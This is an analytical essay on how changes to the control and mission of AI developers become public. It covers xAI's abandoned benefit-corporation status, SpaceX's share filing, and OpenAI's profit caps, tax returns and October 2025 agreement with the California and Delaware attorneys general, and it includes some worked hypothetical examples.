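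Delaware law makes it easier for a company to drop public benefit status but harder to do so without other shareholders knowing. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter requires a board resolution and approval by a majority of the outstanding voting stock. A class of stock votes separately only when the amendment affects that class in certain ways. The 2017 Delaware Code still had a section on special votes and appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders demand a fair price for their shares, for some amendments by public benefit corporations. Legislators have since removed that section, so the ordinary majority now applies.

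If the company holds a meeting to vote on the amendment, the Delaware Code requires it to give shareholders 10 to 60 days' notice and to include the amendment or a summary of it. If enough shareholders sign a written consent instead, the company must promptly notify those who did not sign.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has 60 million common shares and 40 million preferred shares in a single series, each with one vote. Its founder owns 45 million common shares, and several hundred employees own the rest. Ten funds own 4 million preferred shares each.

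As a Nevada benefit corporation, Larkspur would need 40 million common votes and about 26.7 million preferred votes to drop its benefit status. The founder has enough common votes alone but would need seven of the ten funds for the preferred vote. Once those eight holders sign, the employees and the other three funds have no statutory right to be told. In Delaware, Larkspur would need just over 50 million votes in total, so the founder and two funds would be enough, but the employees and the other eight funds would be told soon afterwards.

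Nevada's two-thirds rule protects a mission only if investors care about it enough to vote no. Delaware's notice at least gives an unhappy employee who owns shares information to act on or leak. A Delaware developer can also write a higher voting threshold into its charter, and can then remove it only by the same higher vote.

### What benefit reports could have revealed

The annual benefit report is the one public document required of a Nevada benefit corporation that might have revealed xAI's change of status. Under Chapter 78B, the company must send the report to each shareholder and post it on its website. The report describes how the company pursued its public purpose and assesses its social and environmental performance. The directors must also state whether, in their opinion, the company materially failed to pursue that purpose, and if so, how.

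The statute requires a company to measure itself against a standard that an independent body developed, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to do the assessment or audit the result. The Decoder overstated the requirement when it wrote that an outsider would have to assess xAI's compliance each year.

| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often it must report | Every year | At least every two years |
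| Who receives the report | Shareholders, and the public through the company's website | Shareholders only, unless the charter or bylaws require publication |
| Outside standard | Required, without an audit | Optional |
| Who can sue over a missing report | The company, a director, holders of 2% of a class or series, holders of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the charter or bylaws authorise | The PBC rules give no special remedy |
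| Vote to drop the status | Two-thirds of every class and series | Ordinary majority, unless the charter sets a higher one |
| Notice to shareholders who did not sign a written consent | None required | Prompt notice afterwards |

According to MediaPost, xAI never delivered its benefit reports, though it probably missed only one. A Nevada benefit corporation normally has 120 days after the end of its financial year to send out its report. If xAI's year ended on 31 December, its first report was due by 29 April 2024. By 9 May it was no longer a benefit corporation, so it owed no further reports. An outsider who found no report in 2025 couldn't have known whether xAI was breaking the law or was no longer subject to it.

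The people with a right to sue over the missing report were mostly insiders and large shareholders, and the large shareholders had presumably just voted to end the duty. A plaintiff couldn't win damages from the company for failing to create a public benefit. If the company had no justification, the court may make it pay the plaintiff's expenses, but that would do little to deter a developer raising billions of dollars.

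CNBC connected the change to xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. A month after dropping the status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines there. The company and its supplier had promised pollution controls, but CNBC said these were not in place. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was suing xAI over alleged violations of the Clean Air Act.

The sequence is suggestive, but I would not be the first sceptic to doubt that benefit status would have stopped the turbines.

 

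Chapter 78B would have required xAI's directors to consider the local environment and the community around the site, but they could have given other interests more weight and would have owed the residents no duty. Memphis lost information when xAI dropped its benefit status, because the company would otherwise have had to publish an assessment of its 2024 environmental performance by about the end of April 2025, with the directors' own opinion on whether the company had failed.

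A Delaware PBC doesn't have to publish a report, so outsiders can't infer anything if there isn't one. Its shareholders get a small clue, because every notice of a shareholder meeting must state that the company is a PBC, and a careful reader might notice when that statement disappears.

### Asking to see the records

A shareholder who suspects an unannounced change can ask for documents. xAI's shareholders had to rely on Nevada's inspection rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware narrowed its inspection rules in March 2025.

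Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets any shareholder inspect a company's books and records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. The shareholder must send a written demand under oath. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. Checking whether a PBC's directors have met their duty to balance profit against the public benefit would plausibly count as a proper purpose, since shareholders can sue over that duty.

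The old statute didn't define "books and records", which left judges room to order emails when the formal papers weren't enough. The 2025 amendments limit the term to what Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025), one of whom helped draft them, call core corporate documents. The list includes:

- the charter and bylaws
- board minutes and the materials that directors received in connection with their decisions
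- three years of shareholder minutes, written consents and annual financial statements
- agreements under section 122(18), in which a company can give a shareholder a veto over its decisions

The shareholder must also describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that a court can go beyond the list in two situations. If the company doesn't have certain listed records, the court can order their "functional equivalent". It can also order additional records if the shareholder shows a compelling need for them and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the specific records are necessary and essential.

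These rules still work fairly well for control rights, because most of the documents that create those rights are on the list, but they work badly for contract terms. A Larkspur shareholder could probably obtain the slides that the directors saw before approving the cloud deal. But if the chief executive later used email to widen the cloud company's veto over safety publications, without telling the board, the shareholder would have to prove that those specific emails were essential, which is hard to do without knowing they exist.

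Employees who hold only options have no inspection right under section 220, and people who invested through a separate vehicle generally don't either. The company can also impose reasonable confidentiality restrictions on the records it provides, so a shareholder may learn of a change but be unable to disclose it publicly.

### What SpaceX's share offering made public

xAI's control became much easier to see after SpaceX acquired it. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the merger took effect on 2 February 2026. The public knew about it almost immediately, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) appeared two days later. The details of who held the votes took longer. SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 April and published its registration statement on 20 May, 107 days after the merger.

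Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported, based on the filing, that Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's voting power. According to the amended filing of 1 June, Class B shares carry ten votes each, the Class A shares offered to the public carry one, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Musk can choose those directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

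SpaceX also accounted for its merger with xAI, and xAI's earlier merger with X, as transactions between companies under common control, meaning that the same person or group controlled both sides. It therefore restated its past accounts to include both businesses. Few people probably doubted that Musk controlled xAI, but as a private developer it had never had to disclose its ownership in a public prospectus.

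The merger also changed the position of xAI's outside investors. Tesla, Musk's car company, had put about $2 billion into xAI's Series E preferred stock, which became SpaceX shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026). If xAI had still been a Nevada benefit corporation, any merger that ended that status would have needed approval from two-thirds of every series of stock, including Series E. xAI had removed that protection 21 months before the merger. The same investors hold SpaceX's Class A stock and vote alongside Musk on most matters, but they can't outvote him.

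Axios listed among SpaceX's new business a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic was thus relying heavily on the parent company of its competitor xAI for an essential input, and the public could read about the contract because SpaceX was selling shares.

SOC Investment Group complained in a letter that SpaceX's filing did not mention Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The group also asked whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for a fall in value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SpaceX had warned only in general terms that integrating acquired businesses is complex and costly. These complaints are reasonable, but they concern xAI's financial value rather than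 its mission.

SpaceX could probably rewrite a subsidiary's purpose clause without filing a Form 8-K, so the public might again learn of a change to xAI's charter only if someone orders the state record.

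## OpenAI's profit cap, startup fund and governing documents, 2019 to 2025

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business since the business began in 2019. Anyone may read the nonprofit's annual tax return, the kind of document that outsiders never had for xAI. But the return doesn't cover the business, and the nonprofit's revenue in 2024 was only $691,271. OpenAI privately agreed to many of the terms that mattered to its mission. Outsiders learned of changes from press reports, an SEC filing, a journalist's unsuccessful request and a comparison of old tax returns.

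### The cap on investors' returns

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. OpenAI announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that any further profit would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance, so the limit of 100 times the investment did not apply to everyone, and it expected to agree lower multiples in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported in July that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence. Each cap was a contract term tied to OpenAI's mission because it determined how much profit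 the nonprofit would eventually receive, yet OpenAI could agree a new one without filing anything.

In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The forum post reports no sign that OpenAI had acknowledged the change. The public therefore learned of the increase well before it was due to take effect, but not when or why OpenAI had agreed to it.

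After *n* annual increases of 20%, a cap equals the starting cap × 1.2ⁿ. Ten increases multiply it by about 6.2, and 20 by about 38.3. The table gives the most that someone who invested $10 million could receive. The cap of eight is a hypothetical example of a "single digits" cap.

| | Fixed cap of 100 times | Cap of 100 times, growing 20% a year | Cap of 8 times, growing 20% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
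| At the start | $1 billion | $1 billion | $80 million |
| After 10 years | $1 billion | $6.2 billion (619 times) | $495 million (50 times) |
| After 20 years | $1 billion | $38.3 billion (3,834 times) | $3.1 billion (307 times) |

The cap of eight would pass 100 at the fourteenth increase. These figures assume that the increases compound. If OpenAI instead added 20% of the original cap each year, a cap of 100 would reach 300 after ten years and 500 after 20. Outsiders couldn't tell which method applied without seeing the contract.

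The nonprofit could lose a lot under the growing cap. Suppose the investor's share of the profits, before any cap, comes to $5 billion after ten years. The investor keeps $1 billion under the fixed cap and the nonprofit gets the other $4 billion, but under the growing cap the investor keeps all of it. An investment that starts below its cap and grows by less than 20% a year will never reach it.

Investors had a fair argument for some growth in the cap. A fixed cap becomes less generous the longer an investor has to wait, since a return of 100 times is about 58% a year over ten years but less than 17% a year over 30. That argument doesn't by itself justify a growth rate as high as 20% a year, which is about double the long-run annual return on US shares.

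OpenAI had also announced in 2019 that only directors with no financial stake in the partnership could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Raising the cap looks like such a decision, but there was no public account of the change, so outsiders couldn't check who had voted on it.

The profit cap could have risen at most once before OpenAI replaced the capped interests with conventional equity in the restructuring it announced on 28 October 2025.

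### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund, launched in 2021, invests in young AI companies. Altman legally owned the fund, although a company normally owns its venture fund itself. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reported that OpenAI had marketed it much like a corporate venture arm, while Altman raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions. The fund began with $175 million, and Microsoft was among its investors, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. By the time Altman gave it up, it had more than $325 million in gross assets.

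An SEC filing dated 29 March 2024 revealed that control of OpenAI's startup fund had passed from Sam Altman to Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021. Axios reported the change on 1 April. The filing was made for the fund, and a Form D notice of OpenAI's own share sales wouldn't have revealed who owned it. Altman's ownership had already drawn public questions by then, but the arrangement had lasted more than two years.

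OpenAI told Axios that the fund's original structure was "a temporary arrangement" and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund, Quartz reported. The company said it had used that structure to get the fund running quickly. It also said that the arrangement's temporary nature had been "previously communicated", but did not make clear to whom.

Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

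Toner's account and OpenAI's statement don't directly conflict. Altman could have owned the fund without expecting to profit from it, and OpenAI could have told its investors without telling every director. But the directors had good reason to want to know about his ownership even if he stood to gain nothing, because whoever controls a venture fund chooses which start-ups get its money, and those start-ups may be OpenAI's customers, suppliers or competitors.

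The nonprofit's tax returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 would not have helped an outsider find the fund, because OpenAI didn't list it among the nonprofit's related organisations. The omission may well have been correct, since the form covers organisations that the nonprofit controls or is otherwise formally tied to, and the fund legally belonged to someone else.

The returns do show how OpenAI monitored conflicts of interest. For 2022 and 2023, it reported that the company secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and answered their questions. For 2024, it described a more formal process, in which directors and officers complete a yearly disclosure form and the board's audit committee oversees the policy. In May 2026, two years after the transfer, the House Oversight Committee (2026) sent Altman a letter about conflicts of interest, requesting documents going back to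 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee's work.

### What a charity reports on Form 990

Form 990 is the annual return that most large US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A charity must state on the form whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents, mainly its certificate of incorporation and bylaws, since it filed its previous return. It must describe any such changes in an attached schedule. The IRS's instructions count a change of mission or charitable purpose as significant, but the charity doesn't have to give its reasons.

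The question about governing documents in a charity's annual return doesn't cover every change of control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him. Of the six directors who had served before the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo remained by the end of the month. In its return for that year, OpenAI gave the dates on which directors had joined and left, but answered "No" to the question about governing documents. The two answers are consistent because a charity can replace almost all of its board without amending its bylaws.

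Very few people might see an amendment to the nonprofit's documents. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit's members, who have the power to elect directors and approve amendments, are the directors themselves. They could therefore amend the bylaws without asking anyone outside the board, unless a regulator or an agreement required it. When xAI dropped its public benefit status, by contrast, at least its larger shareholders had to agree.

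The form also appears months after the year it covers. A charity whose financial year ends in December must file by 15 May but can get an automatic six-month extension. OpenAI obtained one for its 2022 return, which moved the deadline to 15 November 2023. Altman signed the 2023 return on 13 November 2024 and the 2024 return on Monday, 17 November 2025, as 15 November fell on a Saturday that year.

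If OpenAI had amended its bylaws the day after Altman signed the 2023 return, it would not have had to report the amendment on Form 990 for another 368 days. A listed company must usually disclose a bylaw amendment within six calendar days. The delay can be longer for Form 990 questions about a charity's conduct during the tax year. If OpenAI had changed a practice on 1 January 2024, the return covering that year would have come 686 days later.

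OpenAI's tax returns are easy to misread because of the delay before they become public. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI stated that its subsidiaries "have a capped profit structure" and that the nonprofit would receive all profits above the cap. Altman signed the return 20 days after OpenAI announced the end of the cap, so the description was accurate for 2024 but out of date when the public first saw it. OpenAI also didn't give the size of the cap or mention that it might grow. The same return does report the nonprofit's change of name to the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, because the question about governing documents covers all changes since the previous filing.

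### The refusal to release governing documents

On another line of Form 990, a charity must say whether and how the public could see its governing documents, accounts and conflict-of-interest policy that year. OpenAI said in its 2021 return that they were "available upon request" and gave the same answer for 2022.

WIRED tested this by asking for the documents, and reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had refused. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix indicated that the policy had changed since 2022 and that OpenAI was following the usual practice of not distributing internal documents. DailyAI treated the refusal as a retreat from the openness OpenAI's name was meant to convey.

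On the form, a charity describes what it did during the tax year and doesn't commit to future conduct, so news reports that called OpenAI's earlier answers a promise slightly overstated them. OpenAI could have truthfully reported providing documents in 2022 and then stopped providing them in 2023. But its 2022 return was due only about ten weeks before WIRED's report, so anyone who relied on the latest return would naturally have expected to receive the documents.

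In its 2023 return, which Altman signed nearly ten months after WIRED's report, OpenAI gave the new policy: "No documents available to the public except as required by law." It used the same sentence for 2024. The exact date of the change is not public, so OpenAI could have disclosed it anywhere from a few weeks to about a year after making it.

Federal tax law requires much less disclosure than OpenAI had been offering. A charity must let people inspect its application for tax exemption and its last three annual returns, and must normally send copies within 30 days of a written request unless it has posted them online. Federal law does not require it to provide its current bylaws.

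| Document | Can anyone demand it from the charity under federal tax law? | Where else an outsider might find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application for tax exemption | Yes, with its supporting papers | The IRS |
| Form 990 | Yes, for three years | The IRS and online databases |
| Current certificate of incorporation | No, only a version submitted with the application | The state where the charity is incorporated |
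| Current bylaws | No, only a version submitted with the application | A state charity regulator, if it holds a copy |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | No, unless the charity submitted it with the application | Usually nowhere |
| Audited financial statements | No | A state charity regulator, in some states |

Under these rules, outsiders can learn more about a charity's founding than about its current governing documents. AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* drew on OpenAI's 2016 application to the IRS, in which OpenAI said it had no plans to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or to play a role in developing commercial products. OpenAI later did both. Its California charity registration includes its original certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. An outsider could order later versions of the certificate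 from Delaware, but the state doesn't keep bylaws.

WIRED's request was therefore a reasonable way to find out whether OpenAI had rewritten its rules after the board crisis, and OpenAI's refusal appears to have been lawful. OpenAI later reported in its 2023 return that it had made no significant changes to its governing documents, which partly answered the question, but the public could not verify this.

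### The word "safely"

A charity must also describe its mission on Form 990. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's 2024 return no longer described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity". He pointed out that the new wording coincided with OpenAI's shift towards a more conventional business. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025. The change was public knowledge by 13 February 2026, 88 days later, when the programmer Simon Willison published a history of the wording.

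*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows each edit to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024. In 2016, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly. It dropped the part about sharing in 2018. In 2021, it changed its aim from helping others build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. It added "safely" in 2022, made no changes in 2023, and for 2024 cut the statement to one sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

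The word "safely" appeared only in OpenAI's IRS returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every previous filing, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune was right that OpenAI had removed all the safety language from the statement, since every earlier version had mentioned safe AI in some form.

OpenAI also deleted the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there since 2016. This may be the more important deletion for understanding who controls OpenAI, because the phrase separated the nonprofit's aim from investors' interests. Without such a phrase, a company can claim to benefit all of humanity while trying to make as much money as possible.

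The new wording may also not reflect a change in OpenAI's mission. OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in public since its 2018 charter, a statement of principles rather than a corporate charter, so it may simply have been making its tax return match its website. Elsewhere in the 2024 return, OpenAI still referred to building AI that "safely benefits humanity", in a passage about the safety committee formed that May. OpenAI gave no reason in the return for the edit. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, had earlier told AP that its mission had remained constant.

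The IRS can use the mission statement on a tax return to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption, as Willison noted. But editing the statement doesn't amend the certificate of incorporation, which sets the nonprofit's legal purpose. In its 2024 return, OpenAI described only one change to its governing documents, the new name. Either it made no other significant change, or its description was incomplete. To find out which, an outsider would have to order the certificate from Delaware and compare it with the earlier versions, though this wouldn't show changes to the bylaws.

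## The attorneys general's agreement with OpenAI: notice before the change

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to notify the attorneys general of California and Delaware before making certain changes to its mission or to the control of its business, and in return they did not oppose its restructuring.

### Why two states had a say

State attorneys general supervise charities because the people a charity is meant to help rarely have the right to sue if its directors misuse its assets. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI cites a state law that gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so it answers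 to both states. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

The nonprofit's most important asset was its control of OpenAI's business. A charity's directors can generally sell an asset if they get a fair price and use the money for the charity's purpose. But Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of critics, argued in an open letter that no price could make up for losing the control that protected the mission. Either attorney general could have gone to court on that argument, so OpenAI needed both not to object.

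### From the December plan to the October deal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems to have started earlier. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, which his office released on 28 October 2025, describes an investigation lasting a year and a half.

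In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation (PBC) to run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own part of the PBC but would have no more power over it than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

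OpenAI completed the deal about ten months later, which gave its critics time to organise. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (9 April 2025) asked Bonta to make sure the charitable assets went to one or more independent nonprofits. LAist reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the same thing. The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that endowed two independent foundations when it became a for-profit business in the 1990s.

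On 5 May 2025, OpenAI publicly dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) assured Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit would continue to control the business and would be a large shareholder in it. The letter became public only after the newsletter Obsolete obtained a copy. In it, OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring and attacked its critics, who could not respond because they had not seen the letter.

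OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. The California memorandum is dated 27 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day, when Jennings announced that Delaware would not object either. Not For Private Gain's comparison shows how much the outcome differed from the original plan.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
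| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Management control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and has an approval right over safety and security decisions |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would at best balance the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
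| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the critics. Jennings's office credited the "engagement and prompting" of the two attorneys general for the decision to keep the nonprofit in charge, and Taylor wrote that OpenAI made several changes as a result of its talks with them. The attorneys general might have insisted on nonprofit control without any petitions, but the petitioners could not have had any influence if OpenAI had first announced the plan on the day it closed the deal.

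The improvement in the nonprofit's stake is especially hard to judge. A $30 billion stake would have been 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was reportedly seeking in early 2025. The final 26% is well above both, but the nonprofit also gave up its right to all profit above the caps, and outsiders can't value that right without knowing the caps. The nonprofit's warrant is also hard to value because it grants an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain feared that this condition would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution.

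Critics lost on several points despite the early notice. The assets stayed with OpenAI's own nonprofit, the profit caps disappeared, and the nonprofit lost its special claim to govern AGI.

### What needs the Foundation's consent

Paragraph 2 of the memorandum gives the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors as long as it holds the Class N stock. The foundation can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that shareholders can remove them too, by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

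Fortune (2026) pointed out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board through the Class N stock. This is true of appointments, but the ordinary shares also help the Foundation protect the directors it has chosen. If every ordinary share carries one vote on removal and the Foundation votes its 26% against dismissing a director, the director's opponents need about 90% of everyone else's shares. They would need only 67% if the Foundation had sold its stake.

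Paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's written approval before the PBC does any of six things:

- amends its corporate governance guidelines
- changes the part of its charter that states the mission
- agrees to sell the company or material assets
- issues more Class N stock
- creates or issues other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for some Class B shares
- amends its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

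This right also lasts only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up.

The Foundation's consent is a weak check because its board overlaps heavily with the PBC's. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they could propose a change as directors of the company and approve it as directors of the charity. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, but it doesn't require the Foundation to publish or explain its approvals.

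### What the attorneys general must hear

Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes. These are a change of control of the PBC, a change to the mission in the PBC's charter, a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or otherwise materially reduces its Class N rights, and a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

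Unusually, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change, whereas a listed company has four business days after amending its charter to report the amendment. The attorney general should therefore hear about a change while the Foundation can still refuse it. California received slightly less notice of the restructuring itself, which OpenAI completed 18 days after its first formal notice, but Bonta's office had already been investigating for well over a year by then. The office would have three weeks to understand a transaction it did not expect, though paragraph 20 lets it hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

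The rules are looser for the Safety and Security Committee, the committee of the Foundation's board that can delay or stop the release of a model. Paragraph 11 requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority but sets no minimum period, so notice the day before would seem to be enough. The PBC gives the committee an approval right over its safety and security actions by contract. Under paragraph 9, OpenAI must send the attorney general that contract and any material amendment to it "promptly", which allows it to do so afterwards.

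An amendment that removed some models from the committee's authority would presumably fall under both paragraphs. But if the Foundation and the PBC amended the contract to cut the committee's time to review a model from two weeks to two days, they could argue that the committee's authority hadn't changed. The attorney general would then learn of the amendment only after it took effect. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument, because neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers is public.

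Paragraph 17 contains the main commitment to give the public new information. It requires the PBC to publish a "fully public" report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission. This requirement goes well beyond the report to shareholders that Delaware law requires of a PBC. But the paragraph doesn't list what the report must cover, so OpenAI could write at length about medical research and leave out a change to the safety committee's contract.

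Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. Jennings's office announced only "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance" and did not specify a number of days. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two states' documents paragraph by paragraph and found that Delaware also gets 21 days' notice of everything on California's list except a move of headquarters. Both states also gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, who were not on the PBC's board.

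### Running the clock

Suppose investors want the right to choose two of the PBC's directors, and the Foundation intends to agree. The Foundation would lose its sole right to appoint the board, so paragraph 19 applies. The Foundation emails its notice to California's attorney general at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027. Under paragraph 20, a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day, which here is Monday 8 March. The Foundation could therefore consent on 29 March at the earliest.

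On 16 March, a lawyer in the attorney general's office finds that the Foundation left out a side agreement in which the investors promise to vote together. A notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete one doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days have not started. The Foundation sends the side agreement at noon on Thursday 18 March, which moves the earliest date for its consent to 8 April, 34 days after the original email.

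The Foundation consents on 8 April. The amendment takes effect on 15 April, and OpenAI announces it the same day. By then, the attorney general has had a complete notice for 28 days. The disclosure lag for the public is zero, but it could be much longer if OpenAI filed the amended charter without a press release.

The rule about incomplete notices gives the Foundation a strong reason not to hide awkward details, since an omission discovered later could mean that it never gave valid notice. The attorney general can ask for more information about a complete notice, but the memorandum doesn't make clear whether such a request pauses the notice period.

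The attorney general also has no veto under the memorandum. If Bonta opposed the amendment, he would have to go to court or persuade the Foundation to refuse consent. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish a notice, but it doesn't forbid the attorney general from publishing one, so whether the public hears in time to object depends on his judgement.

### Changes outside paragraph 19

Many changes that could affect OpenAI's mission would never start the clock.

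| Change at the PBC | Foundation's written approval under paragraph 7 | Notice to California's attorney general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New mission in its charter | Required | At least 21 days before consent |
| Narrower powers for the safety committee | Not listed, but the committee belongs to the Foundation | In advance, with no minimum period |
| Material amendment to the safety committee's contract | Not listed, but the Foundation is a party | Promptly, possibly afterwards |
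| New corporate governance guidelines | Required | None |
| Rewritten contract with a cloud partner | Usually not required | None |
| Sale of new shares with no vote on directors | Not required | None |

The largest gap in paragraph 19's notice requirement is contracts. OpenAI would not have to give notice, for example, if it rewrote its agreement with Microsoft to change who may use its most advanced models. The Foundation would have to approve the new terms only if they amounted to something like a sale of material assets, and the safety committee might have a say if they affected safety or security. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision.

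The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, gives a real example drawn from evidence in Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. A contract of that kind changes neither control of the PBC nor its charter, so paragraph 19 wouldn't require notice of it.

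Dilution of the Foundation's stake doesn't require notice either. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in February, announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. If the Foundation owned 26% at that point and bought no new shares, its stake would have fallen to 26% × 730 ÷ 840, or about 22.6%. The stake would still have been worth about $190 billion, and the Foundation's Class N rights would not have changed. But shareholders who wanted to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would have needed about 86% of the other shares instead of 90%. Several more rounds like this could weaken the Foundation's hold on the board without any notice to the attorney general.

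The notice requirement should cover a decision to give up the Class N stock, but the wording leaves some doubt. Paragraph 19 mentions charter amendments that reduce the Class N rights, but surrendering the shares needn't involve an amendment. The Foundation would presumably have to give notice of the surrender as a change of control, a term the memorandum doesn't define.

An initial public offering could test several of these provisions. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for one. Selling ordinary shares to the public wouldn't in itself require 21 days' notice. If investors insisted on the right to vote for directors, the Foundation would have to approve the new stock and would probably have to notify both states. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish any such approvals and to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would continue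 after a listing.

### The first year

As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no change that would have required 21 days' notice, and no amendment to the PBC's charter. Its assessment is the most detailed available. Lawyers from Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group behind the discovery of xAI's filings, went through 20 commitments and rated OpenAI's compliance with each:

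| Rating | Number of commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 |

The lawyers' rating of "presumed compliant" mostly means that they had seen no sign of a breach and had little way to check. They gave this rating to the 21-day notices, the Foundation's approvals and the regular meetings with the attorneys general. The ratings come from campaigners who opposed the restructuring, but their complaint on these points is that information is missing, and OpenAI could easily address that by publishing some.

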